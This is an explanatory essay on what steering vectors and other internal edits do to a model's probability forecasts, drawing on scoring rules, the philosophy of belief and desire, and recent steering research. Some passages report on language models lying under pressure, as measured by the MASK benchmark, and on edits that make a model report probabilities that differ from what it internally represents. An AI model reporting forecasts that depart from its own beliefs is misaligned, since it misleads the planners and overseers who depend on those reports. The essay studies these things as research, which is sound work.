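# What happens to a predictive model's forecasts when its internal states are edited

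## What separates a forecast from a wish?

A predictive model takes information about a situation and outputs probabilities for what may happen next. Weather services, insurers and robots depend on such models, and people now also put forecasting questions to large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word. Those who run a model can change its forecasts by giving it new information, retraining it, or editing the numbers inside it while it computes. Editing carries a particular risk, because if the edit favours outcomes that somebody wants, the output may reflect that preference while still looking like a prediction.

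Suppose a city is building a bridge that should open on 1 June. A forecaster studies the site reports and gives a 70% chance that it opens on time. The contractor laying the approach road uses that figure to decide when to hire crews. The forecaster is a *predictor*, meaning anything that outputs probabilities for outcomes. The contractor is a *planner*, meaning anything that chooses actions by consulting a predictor. A search algorithm or a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) can also be a planner. Before hiring, the contractor may want to know what would happen if they paid for a night shift. A predictor that gives probabilities for what would follow from an action is a *world model*, and a planner uses it to test plans before acting.

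### Calibration, scoring and honesty

A single forecast is hard to fault, because an event given a 70% chance should still fail to happen 30% of the time. A record of many forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked an American broadcaster's rain forecasts at 42 places over 14 months. At short range, forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard. As Bickel and Kim point out, a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day will be calibrated but will provide no information about tomorrow in particular.

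Scoring rules are a stricter test, because they grade each forecast against what happened. The best known comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no event, the usual form today is the squared gap (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster averaged 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have averaged 0.42.

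If the bridge forecaster believes 70% but reports some number r, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². The expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.25 for reporting either 90% or 50%. No other report does better than the forecaster's true belief, and this is what makes a scoring rule *proper*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the general definition in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*: if outcomes follow a distribution q, the expected score for reporting q is at least as good as the expected score for reporting any other distribution. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty is the plain gap between r and x, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best to claim certainty. Brier wanted to rule out this sort of "playing the system".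 A proper rule no longer guarantees that reporting the true belief is best if the report can influence the outcome, as a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can.

A forecast can agree with the record and still misstate what the forecaster thinks. *Honesty* is agreement between what a predictor reports and what it internally represents as likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has the line in much the same place: a truthful statement matches the facts, and an honest one matches the speaker's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. Meteorologists have had a similar distinction for decades: Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment ("consistency") from the match between a forecast and the weather ("quality"). Usage does vary. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a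 Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor with no stake in outcomes, and their word "honest" includes being calibrated. It is better to keep the two apart, because either can fail without the other. Take a hundred bridges, of which 70 open on time:

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Honest** | Believes 70% for each bridge, reports 70% | Believes 90% for each bridge, reports 90% |
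| **Dishonest** | Knows which 30 will be late, reports 70% for every bridge | Believes 70% for each bridge, reports 90% |

Comparing the calibrated but dishonest forecaster's 70% with the record reveals nothing wrong, yet that forecaster could have warned the contractors about all 30 late bridges. The lost information does worsen the Brier score, which is 0.21 per bridge when it could have been zero. But the score doesn't reveal the dishonesty, because an honest forecaster who knew only the average would also score 0.21.

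Honesty is harder to check than calibration because a forecaster's beliefs, unlike outcomes, are not public. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme but did not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. Researchers who study language models have found a partial solution. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They also raise the same matter in a setting that rewards a false answer, and count the response as a lie if it contradicts that belief. None of the leading models they compared in early 2025 was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are now out of date, but one finding is relevant to the table above. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing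 power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

This method infers belief from behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

### Changing a model from inside

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. The arithmetic depends on a separate set of numbers, the weights, which the network learns in training. In a language model, the activations encode whatever the network has extracted from the text so far. Many world models also keep a *latent state*, a compact list of numbers that represents the whole situation (how far the deck has got, how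 many crews are on site), and predict the future by updating it one step at a time.

An *internal edit* is a change to the activations, the latent state or the sampling process, made while the model runs and not through its input. Engineers often use a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to make some concept or behaviour more likely. To make one, they commonly run the model on two sets of texts, such as descriptions of projects that went well and projects that went badly, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then replace the activations h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the difference and α sets the strength. An edit that changes a forecast of 50% a lot may hardly change one of 99%. An edit to sampling can leave the network's computations unchanged. For example, if a world model simulates a hundred possible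 building seasons, someone can discard the ones in which the steel comes late and count only the rest.

A prompt also changes the activations, but it does so through the input text. If someone types that the steel arrived early, the network processes that sentence with the rest of the text, and anyone who reads the transcript can see it. Changing a forecast by supplying evidence or an assumption through the input is called *conditioning*. Retraining changes the weights, so its effects persist in every later run. An internal edit changes neither the text nor the weights, and removing it restores the original model. The nearest human comparison is perhaps a drug that makes the bridge forecaster cheerful for an afternoon. The forecaster gives higher figures without having read a new site report or learned anything about bridges.

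Whether an edited forecast is honest can depend on where in the network the edit acts. Suppose an edit raises the on-time figure from 70% to 85%. If it acts early, before the model has formed an estimate, the model may now represent 85% as the likelihood, and the report is honest but wrong. If it acts late, after the estimate but before the answer, the model may still represent 70% while reporting 85%, which is dishonest. This distinction follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. If the edit stayed on throughout a test like that of Ren and colleagues, the neutral and pressured questions could both yield the shifted answer, and comparing them would reveal no lie.

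### Direction of fit and the swap test

A standard philosophical illustration of the difference between forecasting an outcome and wanting it comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. In Searle's version, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the two lists end up identical, and the difference appears only when there is a mistake. If the man buys pork chops but the detective has written "bacon", the detective can fix the mistake by changing the word. If the man's own list has "bacon" on it, changing the word doesn't fix his mistake. Searle calls this difference *direction of fit*, meaning whether the list is supposed to match the world, as the detective's is, or the world is supposed to match the list, as with the shopper's.

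Beliefs and desires differ in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* classes expecting with the belief-like attitudes and wishing with the desire-like ones. The date "1 June" has one direction of fit in a forecast of when a bridge will open and the opposite direction in the construction contract. If the bridge opens in July, the forecast was wrong but the contract was not, though somebody may owe a penalty under it.

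A bare probability doesn't show whether it is meant to match the world, as a belief is, or whether the world is meant to match it, as with a desire, so the evidence has to come from how it behaves. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a behavioural test based roughly on the idea that a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to endure. Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that this test fails. In one of their examples, Fred's belief that it will not rain survives his seeing enormous black clouds and agreeing that it looks like rain. In another, a fair-weather fan's desire for the 49ers to win disappears when they start losing. The obvious repair is to require that the perception count as evidence in the person's own eyes, but Sobel and Copp find this circular because the person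 would then already have a belief about the perception, and the test was supposed to explain what a belief is.

These are objections to direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires are. We can sort forecasts from wishes without such a theory, by keeping the evidence fixed and changing which outcome is desired. To the extent that the forecast moves, it is a wish. For example, the same model could be given the same site reports twice, once while working for the city, which wants the bridge open, and once while working for a ferry company that profits from every week of delay. If its on-time figure is 85% for the city and 55% for the ferry company, the 30-point difference comes from the change in desired outcome, since the evidence about the bridge was the same.

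Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, ran essentially this test on people. Subjects saw a financial asset's price history and predicted its price at a later date. They could all earn a bonus for accuracy, and they all received a separate award that rose with the later price for some subjects and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher ones. If anything, self-interest favored the opposite bias, because a cautious subject could hedge by predicting a price at which the award would be small, so that the bonus would help make up for it. Larger accuracy bonuses did not reduce the bias, but the bias was smaller for charts that left less room for doubt. A later version of the paper adds a model in which people behave as if outcomes that pay them more were more likely.

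The swap test depends on the fact that the subjects in that experiment could not affect the price. A builder with a bonus for finishing early may work faster, and it is then good forecasting to give early completion a higher probability when the bonus is larger. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of optimism in language models' forecasts, uses situations that involve third parties and casts the model as an outside observer. Its instructions are to give a probability "regardless of whether it would be a good or bad outcome". This is the right standard, but the instruction does not guarantee that a model will meet it.

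With an edited model, the test also has to cover whoever chose the edit. A steering vector for "things go well", if it works as intended, raises the on-time figure when the client is the city and lowers it when the client is the ferry company. A vector for "the bridge opens on time" raises the figure for both clients, so the model's forecasts alone show no sign of a wish. But if the city's engineers picked that vector because they want the bridge open, and the ferry company's engineers would have picked its opposite, the forecast still depends on what the engineers want.

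### Corrections, distortions and wishes

An edit can move a forecast without turning it into a wish. Take bridges that open on time in 70% of cases, and a model that gives them 60% whoever the client is. An edit might then produce any of these on-time forecasts:

| Result of the edit | Client wants the bridge on time | Client wants a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | 70% | 70% |
| Distortion | 85% | 85% |
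| Wish | 85% | 55% |

A *correction* reduces error. A *distortion* adds error unrelated to what anyone values, while a *wish* adds error that depends on what someone values. Someone who works only for the city cannot tell the distortion from the wish, because both give 85%. Averaging over equal numbers of both clients hides the difference between the wish and the correction, because both averages are 70% even though every wishful forecast is off by 15 points.

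Whether an edit produces a forecast or a wish depends on the errors the model had beforehand, not on the edit's aim. Those errors can only be found by measurement. A gloomy model might give the same bridges a 60% chance of finishing on time when the client wants them on time and an 80% chance when the client wants a delay. An edit that shifts each forecast ten points toward the client's preference brings both to 70%, which removes an error that depended on what the client wanted. If the model was already calibrated and gave 70% in both cases, the same edit produces 80% and 60%, and the forecasts become wishes.

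Edits can also have mixed results, as the Weather Channel's forecasts seem to show. According to Bickel and Kim, its meteorologists did not adjust rain probabilities directly. They changed the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then found the smallest change to a list of weather variables that would fit the new description. This is similar to editing a latent state. Up to six days ahead, where the meteorologists intervened, the forecasts were more accurate than the long-run average. At eight and nine days, where they rarely intervened, the computer's forecasts had squared errors 12% and 8% larger than the average's. Part of this difference must arise because it is harder to forecast further ahead. But there is no reason for calibration to worsen with lead time, and it did, so Bickel and Kim conclude that the meteorologists added considerable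 skill.

Bickel and Kim compared some 169,000 forecasts with hourly rainfall records and found a bias at the low end. When the forecast chance of rain was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. They also attribute this bias to the intervention. The tool appears to have treated every probability below 30% as "dry" and nearly equivalent, which may have caused the bias. If they are right, the same editing procedure corrected some forecasts and distorted others.

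## What does an internal edit do to a probability?

Adding a vector to a model's activations can change a forecast a lot or hardly at all, depending on the starting probability. In the simplest case, the effect is exactly to multiply each outcome's probability by its own factor and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a constant to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Several language models follow this rule closely within a limited range. Outside that range, the edit can have no effect, move the forecast the wrong way, or ruin the output.

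### Building and adding a steering vector

A steering vector v for "the project goes well" is the average of the activations for texts about successful projects minus the average for texts about failed ones. A language model has a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the engineer can start by averaging over the tokens of each text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* with 500 texts in each set, all written by language models.

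Features the two sets share, such as being in English and about construction, mostly cancel out, but all the differences between them remain in v, including unintended ones. If most of the successful projects were bridges and most of the failures were tunnels, v will also push the model toward bridges.

After the engineer adds αv at the chosen layer, the later layers compute from the altered activations. Some researchers record or edit activations only at the last token, and *Activation Addition* (2023), an early paper on the method, took the differences between the activations for pairs of prompts.

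Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason for using the average difference. They prove that when each "bad" text is paired with a "good" one, adding the average difference to the bad texts' activations brings them closer to their partners' activations, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. In multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours on a Llama chat model, the average difference also did better than three other ways of choosing a vector. But the theorem is about distances between activations, so it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are right. Im and Li also point out that a vector that is best on average need not be best for any particular text.

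### From an added vector to a tilted forecast

In its last step, a language model turns a list of numbers h into a probability for each possible next token. It has learned a list g_y for every token y, and the token's score is h·g_y: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The probability, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write in an equivalent form, is

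p(y) = exp(h·g_y) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials for all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Now add αv to h. The score becomes h·g_y + α(v·g_y), and since the exponential of a sum is a product, the new probability is

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(α v·g_y)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. The edit multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the token and the vector but not on h, and so not on the prompt. Reweighting probabilities by the exponential of a score is called a *tilt*. The algebra is the same whether y is one word or a sequence of events.

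For example, suppose a model gives the bridge a 10% chance of opening early, 30% on time and 60% late, and treat each of these answers as a single token. If the vector's scores for them are 1, 0 and −1, the forecast changes with α as follows:

| | No edit | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10% | 34% | 66% |
| On time | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Late | 60% | 28% | 7% |

The probability of "on time" rises at first, because probability is leaving "late", and then falls as "early" gains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified language model, every token's probability rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. They observed the same rise and fall in real models.

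According to the same analysis, in a model that has learned its training data perfectly, a token's score is its average log-probability after the "good" texts minus its average log-probability after the "bad" ones (plus a constant that rescaling removes). A word therefore gains to the extent that it is more likely to follow success stories than failures. The site reports for this particular bridge don't affect the score.

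From the same assumption they prove that small edits make the average log score worse, by an amount that grows with α². The log score is another proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. On a million tokens of web text, real models also got worse with α either above or below 0. But the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are right before the edit. If a model's forecasts about bridges are too pessimistic, a tilt can improve them, even while it makes the model worse at predicting text in general.

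With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to

log-odds after = log-odds before + α(v·g_yes − v·g_no)

The constant-shift formula leaves out several things that happen in real models. They *normalise* h (rescale it to a standard size) before the last step, so doubling α does not double the shift. Engineers also tend to edit a middle layer rather than the last one. Each layer adds its own result to the list it receives, so the added vector carries through to the output. But every later layer also takes the altered list as input, which may change that layer's result in ways the formula doesn't cover.

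Even at the last step, the tilt affects words unrelated to the engineer's purpose, because their lists g_y also overlap with v. When Park and colleagues steered a small Google model toward third-person verbs ("maintains" instead of "maintain"), the unrelated word "to" gained significant probability along the way. They propose a way of adding the vector that disturbs other words less. *FishBack* (2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, and in tests on two models with 8 billion parameters it reduced off-target changes by a median factor of 1.8 to 3.6. A more precise edit still changes the target forecast without any evidence about the bridge.

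The effect of an edit on a forecast also depends on how the model gives the forecast. People often ask a language model to write its probability as a number. Suppose the model would write "70%" with probability 0.6 and "80%" with probability 0.4, for an average of 74%. A tilt that adds 1 to the log-odds of "80%" raises this average only to 76%. If the model instead answered "yes" or "no", and the forecast was its 74% probability of "yes", the same shift in log-odds would raise the forecast to 89%. An edit to an earlier layer might change the estimate itself before the model writes anything, and the formula doesn't predict by how much.

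### Does steering add a constant to the log-odds?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the rule on edits to a middle layer. They start from Bayes' rule. In log-odds, the belief after some evidence is the prior belief plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. They propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the prior. The two effects should then simply add up:

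log-odds = b + aα + γN^c

Here b is the model's starting inclination, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and c to the data. The exponent c is below 1 because each additional example has less effect than the one before.

Their main tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, answered as a character whose attitudes the model did not normally express. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. They tested five characters on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and used the formula to predict the results at steering strengths they had not used to fit it. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. It was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the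 larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

Under the formula, small edits can have sudden effects. For example, with the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and c = 0.5, nine examples give log-odds of −4 + 3 = −1, a probability of 27%. An edit that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 73%. With no examples, the same edit raises the probability only from 2% to 12%. Bigelow and colleagues found jumps of this kind and could predict how many examples it would take for the in-character answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

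If the same rule holds for forecasts, an edit changes the forecast as if the model had received another site report. Adding 1 to the log-odds has the same effect as evidence that is 2.7 times as probable if the bridge will open on time as if it won't. Real site reports would add their own shifts without removing this one, although enough bad news could outweigh it.

Applying these results to forecasts is an extrapolation, because the tasks were narrow and none involved forecasting. They measured the probability that a model answers in character, which is not an estimate of anything in the outside world. The formula describes averages over 100 randomly drawn prompts, so individual prompts may depart from it. It did somewhat worse (0.87) on traits that the models readily express. Nearly all the tasks had only two possible answers, though one with three gave a correlation of 0.96. Steering typically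 worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

### What a shift of 1 costs a planner

Suppose a model is calibrated, and an edit adds 1 to the log-odds of every forecast. If the true probability is p and the edited forecast is q, the expected Brier loss rises by (q − p)²:

| True probability | Edited forecast | Brier loss before | Brier loss after |
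| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.250 | 0.303 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.090 | 0.094 |

The damage is greatest where the outcome is uncertain, and a forecast near 0 or 1 barely moves.

Now suppose the road contractor can either take another job that pays $60,000 for certain or keep the crews free for the bridge. The bridge job pays $100,000 if the site is ready on 1 June and nothing otherwise. The true probability is 50%, so waiting is worth $50,000 on average and the contractor should take the other job. But the edited forecast of 73% makes waiting look worth $73,000, so the contractor waits and earns $10,000 less on average than the other job pays.

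The edit changes the decision only when the certain payment is between $50,000 and $73,000. With or without the edit, the contractor would wait if offered $40,000 and take the other job if offered $80,000. If the certain payment is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, the average loss is about $2,700. As a share of the $100,000 prize, this is exactly half the increase in the Brier loss, so the score measures something that matters to a planner.

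A planner that only has to rank bets is safer, but it can still choose wrongly when the payoffs differ. If all the bets pay the same amount, an edit that adds the same constant to the log-odds of winning each one leaves their order unchanged. But suppose one bet offers a 50% chance of $100,000, worth $50,000 on average, and another offers a 15% chance of $300,000, worth $45,000. The same kind of edit can raise the probabilities to 73% and 32%, so that the bets appear to be worth $73,000 and $97,000. The planner then picks the worse bet, because the edit more than doubles the smaller probability but raises the larger one by less than half.

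Even when the stakes are equal, an edit can change how bets rank if it raises some probabilities more than others. A vector for "the bridge opens on time" might add 1 to the log-odds of the bridge job and nothing to those of a tunnel job. If the unedited forecasts matched true chances of 40% for the bridge and 50% for the tunnel, the edit would raise the bridge to 64% and rank it above the tunnel.

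### The same formula in economics

Economists have derived a tilt from a theory of why people believe what they would like to be true. Caplin and Leahy (2019), whose paper has the same title as Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking*, assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and that beliefs become harder to sustain the further they are from the evidence. If p is an objective observer's forecast and u(y) is how much the person values outcome y, the person chooses the belief q that maximises

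Σ q(y)u(y) − (1/θ) Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the pleasure of anticipation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and θ measures how easily the person can bend their beliefs. At the best q, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain, so the derivative u(y) − (1/θ)(log[q(y)/p(y)] + 1) must be the same for every outcome. Therefore log[q(y)/p(y)] equals θu(y) plus a constant, and

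q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(θu(y))

This is a tilt whose score comes from the person's own preferences and whose strength is θ. An outcome with zero probability stays at zero, so Caplin and Leahy call wishful thinking "not magical thinking". With two outcomes, the distortion is largest when the good one is somewhat less likely than the bad one. For a shift of 1 in log-odds, the largest increase in the good outcome's probability is from 38% to 62%.

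The formula has been used to explain procrastination. Suppose doing a task now has a disutility of 1. Doing it later has a disutility of 0.5 if you turn out to be free and 2 if you turn out to be busy, and both are equally likely. Waiting has an average disutility of 1.25, so it is better to do the task now. With θ = 1, the wishful thinker puts the chance of being free at 82%, expects a disutility of 0.77 from waiting, and waits.

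A planner using an edited forecast may be worse off than this wishful thinker. For the wishful thinker, the total cost of waiting includes a cost for distorting the belief, which brings it to 0.99, only just below the cost of acting now. A planner who receives the 82% from an edited model has no distortion cost and sees only the 0.77, so waiting looks clearly better. Caplin and Leahy also note that their wishful thinker makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different preferences, so an observer would need to know their beliefs as well as their choices to tell the two apart.

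The exponential form comes from using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) allows a broader family of distance measures, which can give distortions of other shapes. In *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) instead model financial analysts who misjudge how precise their information is, to explain why the same analysts react too little to news when forecasting earnings and too much when forecasting capital spending.

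The parallel with language models is also limited because the score in the economists' model is what the person wants, while the score in a steered model, v·g_y, reflects whatever differed between the two sets of texts. The steered model's forecast is wishful only to the extent that v·g_y corresponds to what somebody values.

### Does the edit change the belief or only the report?

The tilt formula gives the edited probability, but it doesn't show whether the model now represents the outcome as more likely or merely gives a different answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes testing this by checking whether later steps in the computation use the edited value.

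Researchers trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, part of which depends on the order of the moves. The models wrote down the state after each move. The researchers then altered a model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. If the model computes from the altered state, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that state. The answer matched this prediction 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer.

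They also tried a common kind of steering vector on the puzzle. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but no more than 13% of the edit's squared length fell in the part of the activations where they had found the state. In two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish, the vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the change a correct prompt normally makes at that layer. The vectors had very little effect when scaled down to the size of that change.

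These experiments show that a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed belief, but they don't prove that steering changes only the report. The language experiments covered only two model–task pairs, chosen because steering worked well there. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that, in the puzzle, later layers might convert the vector into the right sort of state.

A similar test could work for forecasts. If an edit makes a model represent the bridge as more likely to open on time, its forecast of June toll income should go up and its forecast of the ferry company's June income should go down. A vector that merely makes answers more cheerful would raise both. The test needs to check the direction of each change, not just whether related forecasts move, because vectors also affect neighbouring concepts. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for instance, steering a model toward sadness also changed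 how much anger it attributed to a story.

An edit at the last step can change only the probability the model reports, because the model has nothing left to compute for the current token. The edit may still affect later tokens, because the model's output becomes part of its input. After writing "85%", for example, the model may base a plan on that figure. An edit to an earlier layer affects the output both directly and through the later layers' computations, but it can change the model's belief only through those computations. The same edit can therefore shift the belief by a few percentage points and the reported probability by many more.

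### When steering fails or reverses

In practice, steering doesn't always push every forecast in the same direction, as a constant shift would. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, cite earlier work in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the model, the layer and the dataset.

They also found vectors that were good at telling texts that express a concept from texts that don't, but that on average made the model express the concept less when added. They built these vectors from the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and saw the effect in three models and across five concepts. Checking for reversed vectors and flipping their signs improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. So a vector for "the project goes well" might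 be good at separating successful projects from unsuccessful ones and still lower the on-time figure when added.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour to study why steering is unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired texts pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two sets of texts cleanly. Braun argues that steering fails because a single straight direction is often too simple to capture the behaviour. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models showed no improvement and some got worse.

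Choosing the strength of an edit is a separate problem. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts. They counted an answer as a success if it expressed the concept and still dealt coherently with the prompt. Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These averages include many strengths that were too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the best strength varied widely between concepts, and to a lesser degree between prompts.

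When steering is strong enough, the prompt no longer affects the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows without limit, normalisation makes the output depend only on the steering vector. Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering brought the probability of an in-character answer back to about 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

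## What has happened to honesty and calibration when language models were steered?

Steering has made some models better calibrated, mainly when researchers built the edit from a record of the model's mistakes. Other edits changed answers unrelated to their purpose, and one made a model give more answers that its own reasoning had identified as false. There is much less evidence about wishes. The most relevant test, *OptimismBench*, does not involve steering, and its score does not distinguish optimism from pessimism.

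### Corrections learned from past mistakes

In 2023 Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, an early method for making a language model more truthful by shifting the outputs of a few attention heads while it runs. The method improved truthfulness, but it does not always make answers to other questions more accurate or better calibrated. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tried it on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was six to seven percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting. On RACE, a reading test, accuracy hardly changed, but the *expected calibration error* of one model, Mistral, rose from 3 points to 12. Researchers compute this error by grouping answers by the probability the model gave them, then averaging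 the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group. Mistral's Brier score on RACE, another measure of the quality of its probabilities, improved slightly.

Miao and colleagues included inference-time intervention as a rival to their own method, CORAL, which aims at correctness directly. For each option j in a multiple-choice question, they define the model's error as

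r_j = y_j − p_j

where p_j is the model's probability for that option, and y_j is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then train a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the model's activations, to predict this error. For a new question, they add the predicted errors to the model's probabilities. (They first subtract the average predicted error, so that the additions sum to zero, and afterwards replace any negative result with zero and rescale.) Suppose a model gives four options 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the probe predicts errors of −20, +30, −5 and −5 points. The corrected probabilities are 30%, 60%, 10% and 0%, and the model's answer changes from the first option to the second.

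CORAL uses the model's activations to change the probabilities that determine the answer, without adding anything to the activations themselves. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it is closer to an edit to sampling than to a steering vector.

In principle, a probe that learns from errors has little to add when the model is already calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of a group of bridges a 70% chance of opening on time, and 70% of them do. The errors are +0.3 for the bridges that open on time and −0.7 for the late ones, so they average zero. If nothing in the activations separates the late bridges from the others, the probe will learn to predict zero and leave the forecast unchanged, whereas a fixed steering vector would shift it anyway. If something does separate them, the probe can use it to make the forecasts more accurate.

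The size of the benefit for Mistral varied between tests. Miao and colleagues trained their probes on the kinds of questions used in the first three tests, but not on those used in the last four.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CORAL | Calibration error before | Calibration error with CORAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 61.3% | 64.2% | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| RACE | 61.4% | 74.9% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
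| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% | 74.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (new) | 61.9% | 73.5% | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag (new) | 81.2% | 82.4% | 32.9 | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 50.4% | 63.2% | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Math-MC (new) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 20.2 | 3.2 |

Across all three models, CORAL raised accuracy by a relative average of 10% on the familiar tests (about six percentage points) and 14% on the new ones (about eight points). Calibration error fell by about half in both groups. On CommonsenseQA, however, a competing method gave Qwen a lower calibration error than CORAL did, 7 points against 10.

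The useful information was in the network's middle layers. In DeepSeek's model, probes worked best at layers 17 to 21, while corrections based on layers 0 to 6 gave lower accuracy than no correction. The information was also spread across many features. When Miao and colleagues removed 300 features from the activations one at a time, calibration error changed by an average of about 0.01 percentage points.

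CORAL needs thousands of questions with known answers, so a city would need a long record of finished bridges to correct its bridge forecasts this way. Miao and colleagues tested CORAL only on multiple-choice questions, and they found smaller gains when the new task called for a different kind of reasoning. A probe trained on bridges might therefore do little to improve forecasts about tunnels.

### Making stated confidence match accuracy

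A language model may write "I am 90% sure" when its activations contain a better estimate of its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. A linear probe could estimate this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. In Qwen, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy.

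A second probe could predict how much confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). This may be why the model's stated confidence predicted its accuracy so poorly.

To make a vector for steering stated confidence, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the prompt to elicit both high and low confidence about the same question, then took the difference in activations. At the highest strength they report, adding this vector raised Llama's average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The model solved the problems in separate runs without the edit, so the edit did not affect its accuracy. At a fixed strength, this edit distorts stated confidence unless the model is off by the same amount on every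 question.

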